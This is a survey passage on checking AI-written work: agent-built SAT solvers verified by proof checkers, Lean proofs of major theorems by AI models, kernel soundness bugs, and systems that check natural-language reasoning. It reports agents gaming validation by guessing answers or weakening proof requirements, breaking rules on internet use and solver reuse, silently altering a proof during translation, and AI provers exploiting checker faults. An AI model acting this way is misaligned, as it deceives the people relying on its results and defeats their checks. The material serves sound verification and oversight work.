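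These seven cases do not measure how often agents write unsound code. The agents had already used the checkers during development to find and fix invalid proofs, and this test covered only their best finished versions.

### SATLUTION and testing during development

Agents can also improve an existing solver. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents SATLUTION, a system meant to produce a better general-purpose solver. It started from five solvers from the 2024 competition and changed them over 70 cycles. In each cycle, one of Anthropic's Claude models planned the changes and another edited the code.

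Each new version had to pass two stages of tests before the system measured its speed:

- **Basic tests:** the program had to compile and run on 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer.
- **Full validation:** the program had to solve a larger set of past competition problems with known answers. The system checked every satisfying assignment by substitution and every proof of unsatisfiability with an external DRAT checker.

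The system discarded four versions that failed validation of their answers or proofs and eleven that crashed on some formulas because of memory errors. Yu and colleagues had also given the agents written rules, such as a ban on guessing an answer. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without these rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Without the rules, agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and predicting that the formula was satisfiable, and they made edits that accidentally weakened the proof requirement.

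People built the tests and had to step in when agents could not fix wrong answers or memory errors. The project cost less than $20,000 in model use and computing.

The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition's 400 formulas. The top two official entrants solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. Yu and colleagues trained only on the 2024 formulas, so this is good evidence that the improvements carried over to new problems. They ran the comparison themselves, however, so it is not an official competition result.

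They also report that no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. This is reassuring, but it covers only the formulas they tested, so a user still needs a checked proof for a new formula.

### AI-written entries in the SAT Competition

According to the official competition results, an AI-assisted solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, won the 2025 main track, where proofs were mandatory. Green and colleagues report that its developers used language models to optimize an existing solver. Codel and colleagues report that it solved 327 formulas, against 321 for second-placed Kissat-public. It solved more satisfiable formulas (173 against 163) but fewer unsatisfiable ones (154 against 158).

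In 2026, the SAT Competition created separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. These solvers follow the rules of their parent tracks, so an AI-generated solver in the main track must supply proofs, but they cannot win the regular prizes. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026) reports that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the ranking for satisfiable formulas in the parallel AI track. That win doesn't show whether the solver can produce proofs, because satisfiable formulas need only an assignment.

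Green and colleagues write that a general-purpose solver built from more than a hundred of their prototype specialists won "the SAT track" in 2026. They probably mean a ranking for satisfiable formulas, since they name satsuma-iter+kissat as that year's overall winner. If so, the win shows that the combined solver was fast at finding solutions. The evidence that agents can write solvers that produce valid proofs of unsatisfiability comes instead from the experiment on the 189 families.

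### Why the author does not need to be trusted

Proof checking works as well for AI-written solvers as for human-written ones because the checker does not rely on the solver's author. The question is already formal, and the checker tests each answer against the input file. An agent may misunderstand the family of problems, write poor code or try to deceive the user, but a sound checker will still reject every false answer.

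Few programming tasks have this property. Green and colleagues contrast SAT solving with writing an operating system, which has no comparable check for correctness. They suggest data compression as another suitable task, because one can decompress the file and compare it with the original. If only tests are available, an agent can write a program that passes them without solving the problem. Green and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents replaced a complete search with an approximation whose wrong answers had the right format.

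### What the check leaves open

A solver that always answers "unknown" never makes a false claim, but it is useless. Some specialists come close to this on part of their task. Two of the three solvers for a family of integer equations can find solutions but have no way to prove that none exist. On a large family of circuit formulas, the DRAT specialist solved 166 of 520 validation formulas, while the baseline solved 499. A checker cannot fix a solver's failure to answer, so users need a general-purpose solver to fall back on.

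A correct specialist may also be too slow in practice. Green and colleagues built specialists from formulas extracted from five real systems, then ran them in those systems on new tasks. In the table, a figure above 1 means the specialist was faster than the system's usual method. The comparisons cover only tasks that both methods completed.

| System and task | Without checking | With checking | Tasks compared |
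|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan: compare circuits | 3.47 | 2.17 | 8 of 16 |
| ORFS: compare circuits | 2.81 | 1.21 | 32 of 32 |
| CBMC: verify C programs | 0.38 | 0.11 | 13 of 15 |
| Kani: verify Rust programs | 0.76 | 0.59 | 3 of 7 |
| Conda: choose software packages, against its older method | 1.20 | 0.89 | 1 of 4 |
| Conda, against its newer method | 0.053 | 0.040 | 2 of 4 |

The specialists helped with circuits but not with most of the other tasks, even though they had usually beaten the baselines on the extracted formulas. This is partly because the usual methods don't produce proofs, and some reuse work from one query to the next, which the specialists cannot do. In Conda, a formula may have many equally correct satisfying assignments, and the one the solver returns can change which packages are finally selected.

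A valid proof also does not show that the agent followed its instructions. Green and colleagues audited the 567 runs and found violations in seven, where the agent had used the internet or included an existing solver in its program. The checkers accept correct answers whichever solver produced them, so the audit used language models to search the agents' transcripts and code. Green and colleagues then reviewed the flagged cases by hand and repeated the seven runs.

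The most serious remaining risk is to the machine that runs the solver. A program can write a valid proof and still delete files or send private data elsewhere. If it can replace the input formula or the checker, the verdict "verified" becomes worthless. The user should therefore run the solver in isolation, with no access to the network or the checker, and give the checker a separate copy of the original formula. In the experiment, the agents worked in containers, but the restriction on their internet access relied on a disabled search tool and an instruction in the prompt. Green and colleagues concluded that full network isolation would have been more robust.

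## AI-written mathematical proofs checked in Lean

Bjørner and colleagues report that at the end of the June 2025 seminar, Heule said proof logging should have potential with large language models. The idea has gone furthest in mathematics. In 2026, AI models solved several famous open problems and wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, so that a separate program could check every step. Someone has to translate a theorem into Lean's language before a program can check its proof, whereas a SAT problem is already a list of clauses. An AI model that keeps trying until a proof passes may also find faults in the checker that a SAT solver would hardly ever hit by chance.

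### The kernel and the untrusted programs around it

Lean stores a finished proof as a proof term, an expression that records every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel checks the term against the theorem and accepts it only if it proves the theorem under the rules of Lean's logic. Suppose the theorem is "if a and b hold, then b and a hold", and let h stand for the assumption that a and b hold. The term ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ is a proof, because h.2, the second half of the assumption, proves b, and h.1 proves a. If a faulty program wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would reject it, because h.1 proves a where a proof of b is required.

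Authors rarely write whole terms. They use tactics, which are commands that search for part of a proof, and Lean's elaborator fills in details the authors leave out. An AI model writes the same kind of text as a human author. Nobody has to trust the model, the tactics or the elaborator, because the kernel checks the resulting term.

| Role | SAT solving | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Clauses in the input file | Formal statement and the definitions it uses |
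| Search (untrusted) | Solver | AI model and tactics |
| Filling in details (untrusted) | Elaborator such as DRAT-trim | Lean's elaborator |
| Record of the steps | LRAT proof | Proof term |
| Final decision | Verified checker | Kernel |

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) verify cryptographic code for an Ethereum Foundation project. Two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them all, so a mistake by either prover cannot make a false theorem pass.

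Lean's kernel is harder to get right than an LRAT checker. RUP is a single rule about clauses, while the kernel has to handle definitions of numbers, functions, spaces and anything else a mathematician may want to define. The official kernel is also a C++ program with no correctness proof.

Like cvc5, Lean allows holes in proofs. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add a new axiom, and the kernel will accept theorems that depend on either. Users therefore also run an axiom audit, a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three: the axiom of choice, an axiom that makes equivalent statements equal, and one about grouping objects into classes. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and the audit finds no "sorry" and no undeclared axiom.

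### Three proofs from 2026

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

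The Lean version is 3,753 lines long. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild from the source files. The auditors ran the proof through three kernels: the official one, nanoda (written in Rust) and lean4lean (written in Lean). The theorems depend on 55,855 definitions and other theorems, mostly from existing libraries, and on no axioms beyond the usual three. The file exported for the outside kernels is 394 MB, which is large for such a short proof but far smaller than the almost 200-terabyte Pythagorean triples proof.

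The auditors also checked the theorem's statement by unfolding its definitions, which confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces rather than Banach spaces in general, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. They then removed the word "closed" from the statement, and the proof no longer passed. It should fail, because the altered statement is false. For any operator T and any nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself and that is too small to fill the whole space.

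Anthropic's researchers also read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation. The theorem contradicts two preprints from 2023, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, which claim that every such operator has a suitable subspace. Go Check Yourself concludes that both are wrong unless Lean's logic, its kernels or the library's definitions are unsound.

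OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, released on November 24, is much longer. It shows that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page preprint with a partial machine-checked proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt 592 modules of Lean code and that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted them.

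"Partial" refers to another result in the preprint, on how hard it is to detect duplicates in a list, which OpenAI had formalized for a special kind of network but not for general Boolean circuits. The auditors wrote the missing step in Lean themselves. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) is a human account of the faster multiplication method, which OpenAI had published in October, and gives an explicit algorithm.

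The largest example is a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a gap in an earlier version that took a year to repair. Anthropic reports that Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

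That is roughly 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper. Wiles could cite earlier results and skip obvious steps, while Claude had to prove most of the background from scratch. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities but supplied none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was one line stating the theorem.

The agents divided the work into about 30,000 theorems on a shared platform. The platform checked each proof assuming that the theorems it cited were true, so it could mark the whole tree as proved without checking it as a whole. If theorem A cited B and B cited A, each proof would pass on its own. Götz and colleagues ruled out this kind of circular reasoning in parallel SAT proofs by numbering the clauses. The plan for the final recheck of Fermat's theorem was to recompile the whole tree, match each proof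 to its statement, audit the axioms and confirm that no chain of citations led back to its start. The recheck covered 29,511 theorems.

Agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. In one case, a Claude agent approved a lemma that canceled a multiplication by r from both sides of an equation between maps. Another agent objected that different maps can become equal after the multiplication. Similarly, on a 12-hour clock, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of the false lemma, so it could not have led to a false theorem, but agents could have wasted hours trying to prove it.

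The run used about six billion output tokens (pieces of text) from a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Smaller projects cost far less. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to have agents formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten problems would cost roughly $2,000, excluding the later work of writing the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

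According to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude has more than 175,000 modules, and two independent verifiers accepted them. People could not read a proof of this size line by line. In practice, they read the final statement, the definitions it uses and, if there is one, a separate explanation in ordinary language.

### Encoding a theorem as a formula

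Solver users faced the problem of a misstated theorem before AI provers did. The Pythagorean triples proof shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, and the result about coloring numbers follows only if that formula describes the coloring problem correctly. If the program that wrote the clauses had mistakenly included 3, 4 and 6 as a triple, the formula would forbid some valid colorings and might be unsatisfiable even though a valid coloring existed. A proof checker would still accept the proof, because it reads only the formula.

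Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, who had checked the Pythagorean proof in Coq, also closed this gap. They stated the coloring problem in Coq and proved that the formula and its symmetry breaking represent it correctly. With such a proof, called a verified encoding, readers trust a short mathematical definition of the problem instead of the program that writes the clauses.

*PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that does this in Lean for VeriPB proofs. Its main example is the independent set problem, which is to choose as many points of a graph as possible with no line between any two of them. The encoding has a 0-1 variable for each point, equal to 1 if the point is chosen. For each line between points u and v, the constraint ¬xᵤ + ¬xᵥ ≥ 1 prevents choosing both, and a final constraint requires at least k chosen points.

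A simple example of an encoding error uses five points in a ring, each joined to its two neighbors. Points 1 and 3 form an independent set of size 2. If the encoder wrote a constraint for all ten pairs of points instead of the five joined pairs, no two points could be chosen together. The constraints for k = 2 would then be contradictory, and a solver could write a valid proof of this. Even a verified checker such as CakePB would accept the proof, because the constraints as written do contradict each other.

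A verified encoding in PBLean has three parts:

1. A function translates the problem into constraints.
2. A theorem shows that if the constraints have no solution, the problem has none either.
3. A second theorem combines this with the checked VeriPB proof to give a result about the original problem.

The faulty encoder would fail at the second part, because nobody can prove the theorem for it. A person still has to read Lean's definition of an independent set, but the definition is much shorter than a file of constraints.

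PBLean produces a Lean theorem that other Lean proofs can use, whereas CakePB prints only a verdict. Szeider uses such theorems to compare Paley graphs, which are built from square numbers and a prime p. The largest independent set has six points for p = 97 but five for p = 101. For each prime, a VeriPB proof gives the upper bound and an explicit set of points gives the lower bound. A short Lean argument then combines these bounds to show that the size does not always grow with p. Szeider also uses PBLean to confirm the Schur numbers for two and three colors.

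### Formal statements and proofs written by AI

When an AI model translates a written proof into Lean, the two versions may contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example using the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, although p(0) is 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the translated proof. The claim is true, but someone who thought Lean had checked the written proof would have been misled.

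They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function's solution by the first m + 4 derivatives of the function itself. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 because it sums a series whose terms shrink with the fourth power of the frequency, while the terms in the paper's series shrink with the third power. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument.

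Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The differences between the two matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, because the kernel never checked that version. They do not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, just as a SAT proof is valid whether or not it reflects the solver's search.

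Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical text in general is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. The difficulty comes from resolving ambiguities in ordinary language. So no program can translate every such text correctly, but an expert can still compare one short theorem with its Lean version.

The amount an expert has to compare varies widely. Fermat's theorem involves only whole numbers and powers, so its Lean statement fits on one line, and a wrong definition inside the 13 million lines could not change what that line means. The invariant subspace theorem depends on definitions of Hilbert spaces, operators and closed sets, so the auditors had to unfold those too. OpenAI made the task easier for ten results released in August 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file names twelve main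 Lean statements and the axioms behind each, so a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

The gap is usually wider in software, where no famous theorem defines what the program should do. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The guarantees have explicit bounds. For example, the proofs for a RISC-V chip library show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover multithreaded programs, larger inputs or wrong output.

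Bugs can still appear just outside such bounds. The blog kirancodes.me describes an overnight test of a compression library verified in Lean. Claude ran more than 105 million trials and found four crashing inputs and one memory vulnerability. None of these contradicted a proof. One bug was in a part of the library that had no specification, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. Klaus and colleagues' pipeline has similar boundaries, because it relies on tools that translate Rust code into Lean and on libraries that define what the cryptography should compute.

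Koomullil measured the effect of an incomplete specification. He had Lean check conditions on the file operations that an AI agent proposed, then injected unsafe operations. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe operations, while the Lean system blocked 67% of them and no harmless ones. The remaining third got through because they satisfied the conditions as written. A better kernel would not have helped, since the proofs were valid. A log of these cases showed which conditions to extend.

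### Provers that search for anything the checker accepts

A SAT solver's log would hit a fault such as DRAT-trim's missing check only by chance. An AI prover may try thousands of variants and keep whichever one passes. If the theorem is false or very hard, a fault in the checker may be the easiest way to get a proof accepted, and the search can end there even if nobody intended to cheat. Four cases from Lean show where such faults can lie:

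| Case | What accepted it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A file changes the meaning of "+" | The build, a rechecking tool and the axiom audit | Comparison with a trusted statement |
| Kernel bug fixed on July 22, 2026 | The kernel, with a malicious program in the same process | Checking in a separate process |
| Kernel bug fixed on July 28, 2026 | The kernel, even in a separate process | An up-to-date second kernel |
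| Compiled code that disagrees with Lean's logic | Lean up to version 4.33.1 | The axiom audit |

The first case, from *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), is a file that redefines addition as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the line now means that 1 times 0 is 0. But a person who reads only the displayed theorem sees a false statement with a valid proof. Rute adds that Lean was tricked in a subtler way in a case involving the AI company DeepSeek.

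With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found the bug that was fixed on July 22, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The bug added little danger, because a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The bug fixed six days later was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive integer when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", but it exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of certain definitions. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after receiving a bug report.

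The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation that the proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part the official kernel never inspected. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. If faults occurred at random, one false proof would almost never pass two separately written checkers. A prover that can look for both faults removes much of that protection, especially when bug reports are public and users are slow to update.

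Different kernels can also share bugs, so their checks are not always independent. The program lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied this part of the design. In the invariant subspace audit, nanoda's acceptance was therefore stronger additional evidence than lean4lean's. The auditors used Lean 4.34.1, which was released after all these fixes.

Lean's developers recommend checking untrusted proofs with a program called Comparator. The user supplies a trusted file that contains the intended theorem with "sorry" as its proof, and the AI prover supplies a file with a full proof. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the program builds each file in isolation and then confirms that:

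- the theorem and every definition used in its statement are the same in both files
- the proof uses only permitted axioms
- the kernel accepts the proof, as does nanoda if the user has enabled it

Comparing the two versions of the theorem exposes a redefined "+", because they no longer match. Anthropic used Comparator to confirm that Claude's version of Fermat's theorem matches the one in Mathlib. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the user has not already run the untrusted file, which could have altered the trusted one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Comparator did not stop the July 28 bug and urges users to update nanoda as well.

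Comparator cannot protect a statement that leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. Suppose the task is to replace X with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X. A prover can define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The kernel accepts the proof and no axiom is missing, but the proof does not show whether the hypothesis is true. Lean's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a prover fills in a definition.

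Developers of independent kernels can also test them on proofs that a correct kernel must reject. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* includes a false rule for calculating with whole numbers. A correct kernel derives the rule itself and detects the mismatch. A faulty kernel compares the supplied rule with itself, so it accepts a proof of a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference notes that some soundness bugs in Lean's kernel affect Comparator unless users add an external checker such as nanoda.

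### What compiled evaluation adds to the trusted base

The last case in the table concerns a shortcut that PBLean also uses. PBLean can check a VeriPB proof in two ways. One turns every step into part of a proof term, so that the kernel checks them all. The other uses a checking function written in Lean, for which Szeider proved once that if it returns "true", the constraints have no solution. Lean then compiles this function to machine code and runs it, which is much faster:

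| Paley graph | Lines in the VeriPB proof | Solving | Kernel checks every step | Compiled checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 13 | 35 | 0.06 s | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| p = 29 | 233 | 0.05 s | 19.9 s | 0.9 s |
| p = 37 | 554 | 0.1 s | Over 60 s | 1.3 s |
| p = 101 | 62,924 | 29 s | Over 60 s | 200 s |

With the compiled checker, the kernel checks the theorem about the function but not the individual steps. It accepts the result "true" under an axiom that compiled code agrees with Lean's logic, which adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted base. Szeider considers the compiler mature. Anyone who does not want to rely on it can use the slower method, but only for small proofs.

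Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how the axiom can fail. The company's researchers were testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6 when they found a fault in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If the part started at an extremely high position, Lean's logic gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, including Fermat's. The kernel had no bug. The axiom audit exposes the trick by listing the extra axiom that compiled evaluation needs.

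That warning is less helpful for PBLean, because every theorem proved with the fast method depends on such an axiom, whether or not anything went wrong. The checker also replaces one of its data structures with a faster version when it runs. Szeider's correctness proof covers the original, and Lean does not require a proof that the replacement behaves the same way, so users also have to trust that it does.

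CakePB avoids this problem because its compiler has been proved correct, but it does not produce a Lean theorem. A cautious user could run both CakePB and PBLean on the same VeriPB proof. CakePB would guard against an error in Lean's compiler, and PBLean's verified encoding would guard against a formula that does not match the problem.

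## Step-by-step checking of reasoning written in ordinary language

Most questions people ask AI models, such as whether a contract allows early termination, have no agreed formal statement that a program like Lean could check. Some recent systems therefore translate part of the model's reasoning trace into a more regular form. They check what they can with a program and leave the rest to a model judge, which is a language model instructed to accept or reject a piece of reasoning.

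Three systems divide the work of checking reasoning differently. *ProofSketch* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2025) checks short factual claims with a symbolic procedure. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a reasoning trace into a small programming language. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) rewrites an answer as a series of small changes, and a model judge must accept each one.

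| | ProofSketch | VeryTrace | Theoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a step is | A claim such as "Anne is kind" | A calculation, assumption, deduction or conclusion | A change to a list of statements, with one justification |
| Who checks it | A program | A program if the step can be executed, otherwise a model judge | A model judge |
| What passing means | Every claim follows from the given facts and rules | The trace passed every check | The starting list and every change survived the judges' objections |

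### True claims that do not support the answer

ProofSketch works on puzzles from a test set called ProofWriter. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules in simple English and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A program first applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows. If the resulting list of facts answers the question, the program returns that answer as certified. Otherwise, a language model writes up to four short sketches, each with an answer and a few claims of the form "Anne is kind" or "Anne is not kind". The program looks up each claim in its list and certifies the first sketch whose claims all pass.

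Sheshanarayana and Magar tested three small models on 300 puzzles:

| Model | Answers certified | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 52% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42% | 68% |

Mistral-7B had the highest share of certified answers, at 84%, but the lowest share of correct ones, at 52%. At least 32% of its answers, or 38% of the certified ones, were therefore certified but wrong.

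The program can certify a wrong answer because it checks the claims but not whether they imply the answer. Suppose a puzzle states that Anne is kind and that kind people are nice, and the question is whether Anne is tall. The correct answer is "unknown". The program would still certify a sketch that answers "true" and claims that Anne is kind and nice, because both claims are correct. A RUP checker would reject the equivalent SAT proof, in which every clause is valid but the log never reaches the empty clause.

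A model can get certificates by restating the given facts. The program cannot certify a sketch that it fails to parse. The symbolic stage gives the same result for every model, so it settled at most 42% of the puzzles. At least half of Mistral-7B's certificates must have come from sketches.

Adding the missing check would leave the model little to do, because if the claims follow from the given facts and the answer follows from the claims, the program could have derived the answer itself. ProofSketch improved accuracy over ordinary prompting, which reached at most 48% with Mistral-7B, but its certificate is weak evidence that an answer is right.

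### Calculations checked by a program, meaning checked by a model

VeryTrace uses four types of step. A COMPUTE step contains an expression, which a program evaluates and compares with the result in the trace. An ASSUME step brings in a premise from the problem. A DEDUCE step draws a conclusion by a named pattern, such as "A implies B, and A holds, so B holds", or by a looser pattern called direct deduction. A CONCLUDE step gives the answer.

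The program also confirms that each step relies only on earlier ones, which rules out circular reasoning. It tests any constraint it can execute, such as a rule that a robot never enters a blocked square. Model judges assess the assumptions, the deductions, the remaining constraints and whether the conclusion follows. If a check fails, the system sends the step number and the reason back to the model that wrote the trace, which can try again for up to five rounds.

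How much the program can check depends heavily on the subject. These are the results for the strongest model that Zhong and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking:

| Task | Calculations checked by program | Constraints checked by program | Accuracy without VeryTrace | Accuracy with VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81% | 11% | 83% | 90% |
| Planning a robot's route | 62–71% | 36–43% | 60% | 89% |
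| Family relationships in short stories (CLUTRR) | 3% | 1% | 36% | 70% |

The gain in mathematics is two more problems out of 30. For family relationships, model judges did nearly all the checking, and Chain-of-Verification, a simpler method in which the model writes questions to test its own answer, also reached 70%.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the program's checks with model judges. Accuracy fell from 90% to 83% in mathematics and from 82% to 77% on the largest robot maps, but it barely changed on the smallest maps. The program seems to help most with long chains of exact steps.

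In a separate test on traces for school mathematics problems, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty traces and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. It is therefore fairly accurate as a filter, but it is not a sound checker.

Translation is another weak point. A model that has already read the trace may describe the problem in a way that makes the trace look right, so VeryTrace has one model extract the facts, assumptions and constraints from the problem alone before another model translates the trace. However, VeryTrace also tells the translator to add any further assumptions it finds in the trace. The judge then tests each ASSUME step against the combined list, so a wrong premise in the trace can end up on the list it is checked against.

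### An error without a false equation

A short example shows what checking calculations can miss. A shirt costs $40 and is reduced by 25%. Members get a further 10% off the reduced price. What does a member pay? A model might reason as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Add the discounts | 25 + 10 = 35 | Correct |
| Take 35% of the price | 0.35 × 40 = 14 | Correct |
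| Subtract | 40 − 14 = 26 | Correct |

The correct answer is $27, because 25% off leaves $30 and 10% off that leaves $27. The trace relies on the unstated premise that both percentages refer to the original price, which contradicts the problem.

In VeryTrace, this could become three COMPUTE steps that all pass. The judge of the conclusion might not help, because it is told to treat all earlier claims as valid. If the translator wrote out the premise as a separate assumption, a judge could compare it with the problem, but nothing guarantees that the translator will do so.

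These errors can be very common. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, ran LLaMA-2-7B-chat on school mathematics problems and found that 67.1% of the wrong traces contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3. Every equation in its trace was correct, but it arrived at $82 instead of $18. LLaMA-2-7B-chat is an old and weak model, so the share may be different for current ones.

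### Certifying an answer or declining to give one

Theoria's format is designed to make such premises explicit. A proof starts with a list of statements taken from the problem, together with the quantity to find. Each step turns the list into a new one and gives a single justification, which must be a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem. The justification has to account for every difference between the two lists. For step i, this condition is Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ), where Δ is the set of changes from list Sᵢ₋₁ to list Sᵢ, and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the evidence eᵢ permits.

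In the shirt example, a step might add "the total discount is 35% of $40" and justify it with the computation 25 + 10 = 35. The sum is correct, but it does not show that both percentages apply to $40, so a judge should reject the step. The format makes the faulty premise easier to detect, but detection still depends on a model.

One model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution in this format. Specialized judges then examine the starting list and each step. A filter can overrule objections that it classifies as pedantic. In a published 16-step proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, a judge rejected a step that shortened a label, and the filter overruled the objection. Another stage can resolve an objection by adding a standard convention to the proof as an extra premise. If any objection remains after a limited number of repairs, Theoria declines to answer,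 a policy that Saldivar and Slivinski call certify-or-decline.

They tested it on 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned-up version of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam:

| | Number of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, all questions | 185 | 83.8% |
| Certified by Theoria | 105 | 91.4% |
| Declined (accuracy of the solver's answer) | 80 | 72.5% |

Theoria certified 57% of the questions, and the error rate among certified answers was about half the solver's overall rate. It declined the other 80, withholding 22 wrong answers and 58 correct ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but not for everyday questions.

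Saldivar and Slivinski also report 100% accuracy if certified answers that differ from the answer key but are defensible count as correct. A panel of four AI models reviewed the nine disputed answers. It consistently favored Theoria on two and the answer key on one, and was inconclusive on the other six, so the stricter figure of 91.4% is more reliable.

Withholding a suspect answer can also be better than retrying it. Hegde's detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers as probably wrong. Retrying them fixed 58 wrong answers but made 50 correct ones wrong, a net gain of eight. Withholding them would have left 779 answers, of which 39% were correct, compared with 28% of the full set.

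The best evidence for Theoria's format comes from 95 proofs with one planted error each. Saldivar and Slivinski compared judges that examined each step with a single judge that read the whole proof, using the same model, GPT-5.5, for both:

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by step judges | Caught by whole-proof judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
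| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |

The step judges caught 94.7% of the errors, and the whole-proof judge caught 83.2%. The difference came entirely from hidden premises and fabricated citations, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. The format gives no advantage in catching wrong numbers, because they are visible in ordinary prose too.

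This advantage did not lead to more accurate answers on the expert-level questions. When two models each rated their confidence in every answer as a whole, 97 and 98 of their top 105 answers were correct, compared with 96 of Theoria's 105. These differences are too small to be meaningful. But the three methods often failed on different questions, so combining them helped. Of the 67 answers that all three accepted, 65 were correct.

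### The cost of a certified answer

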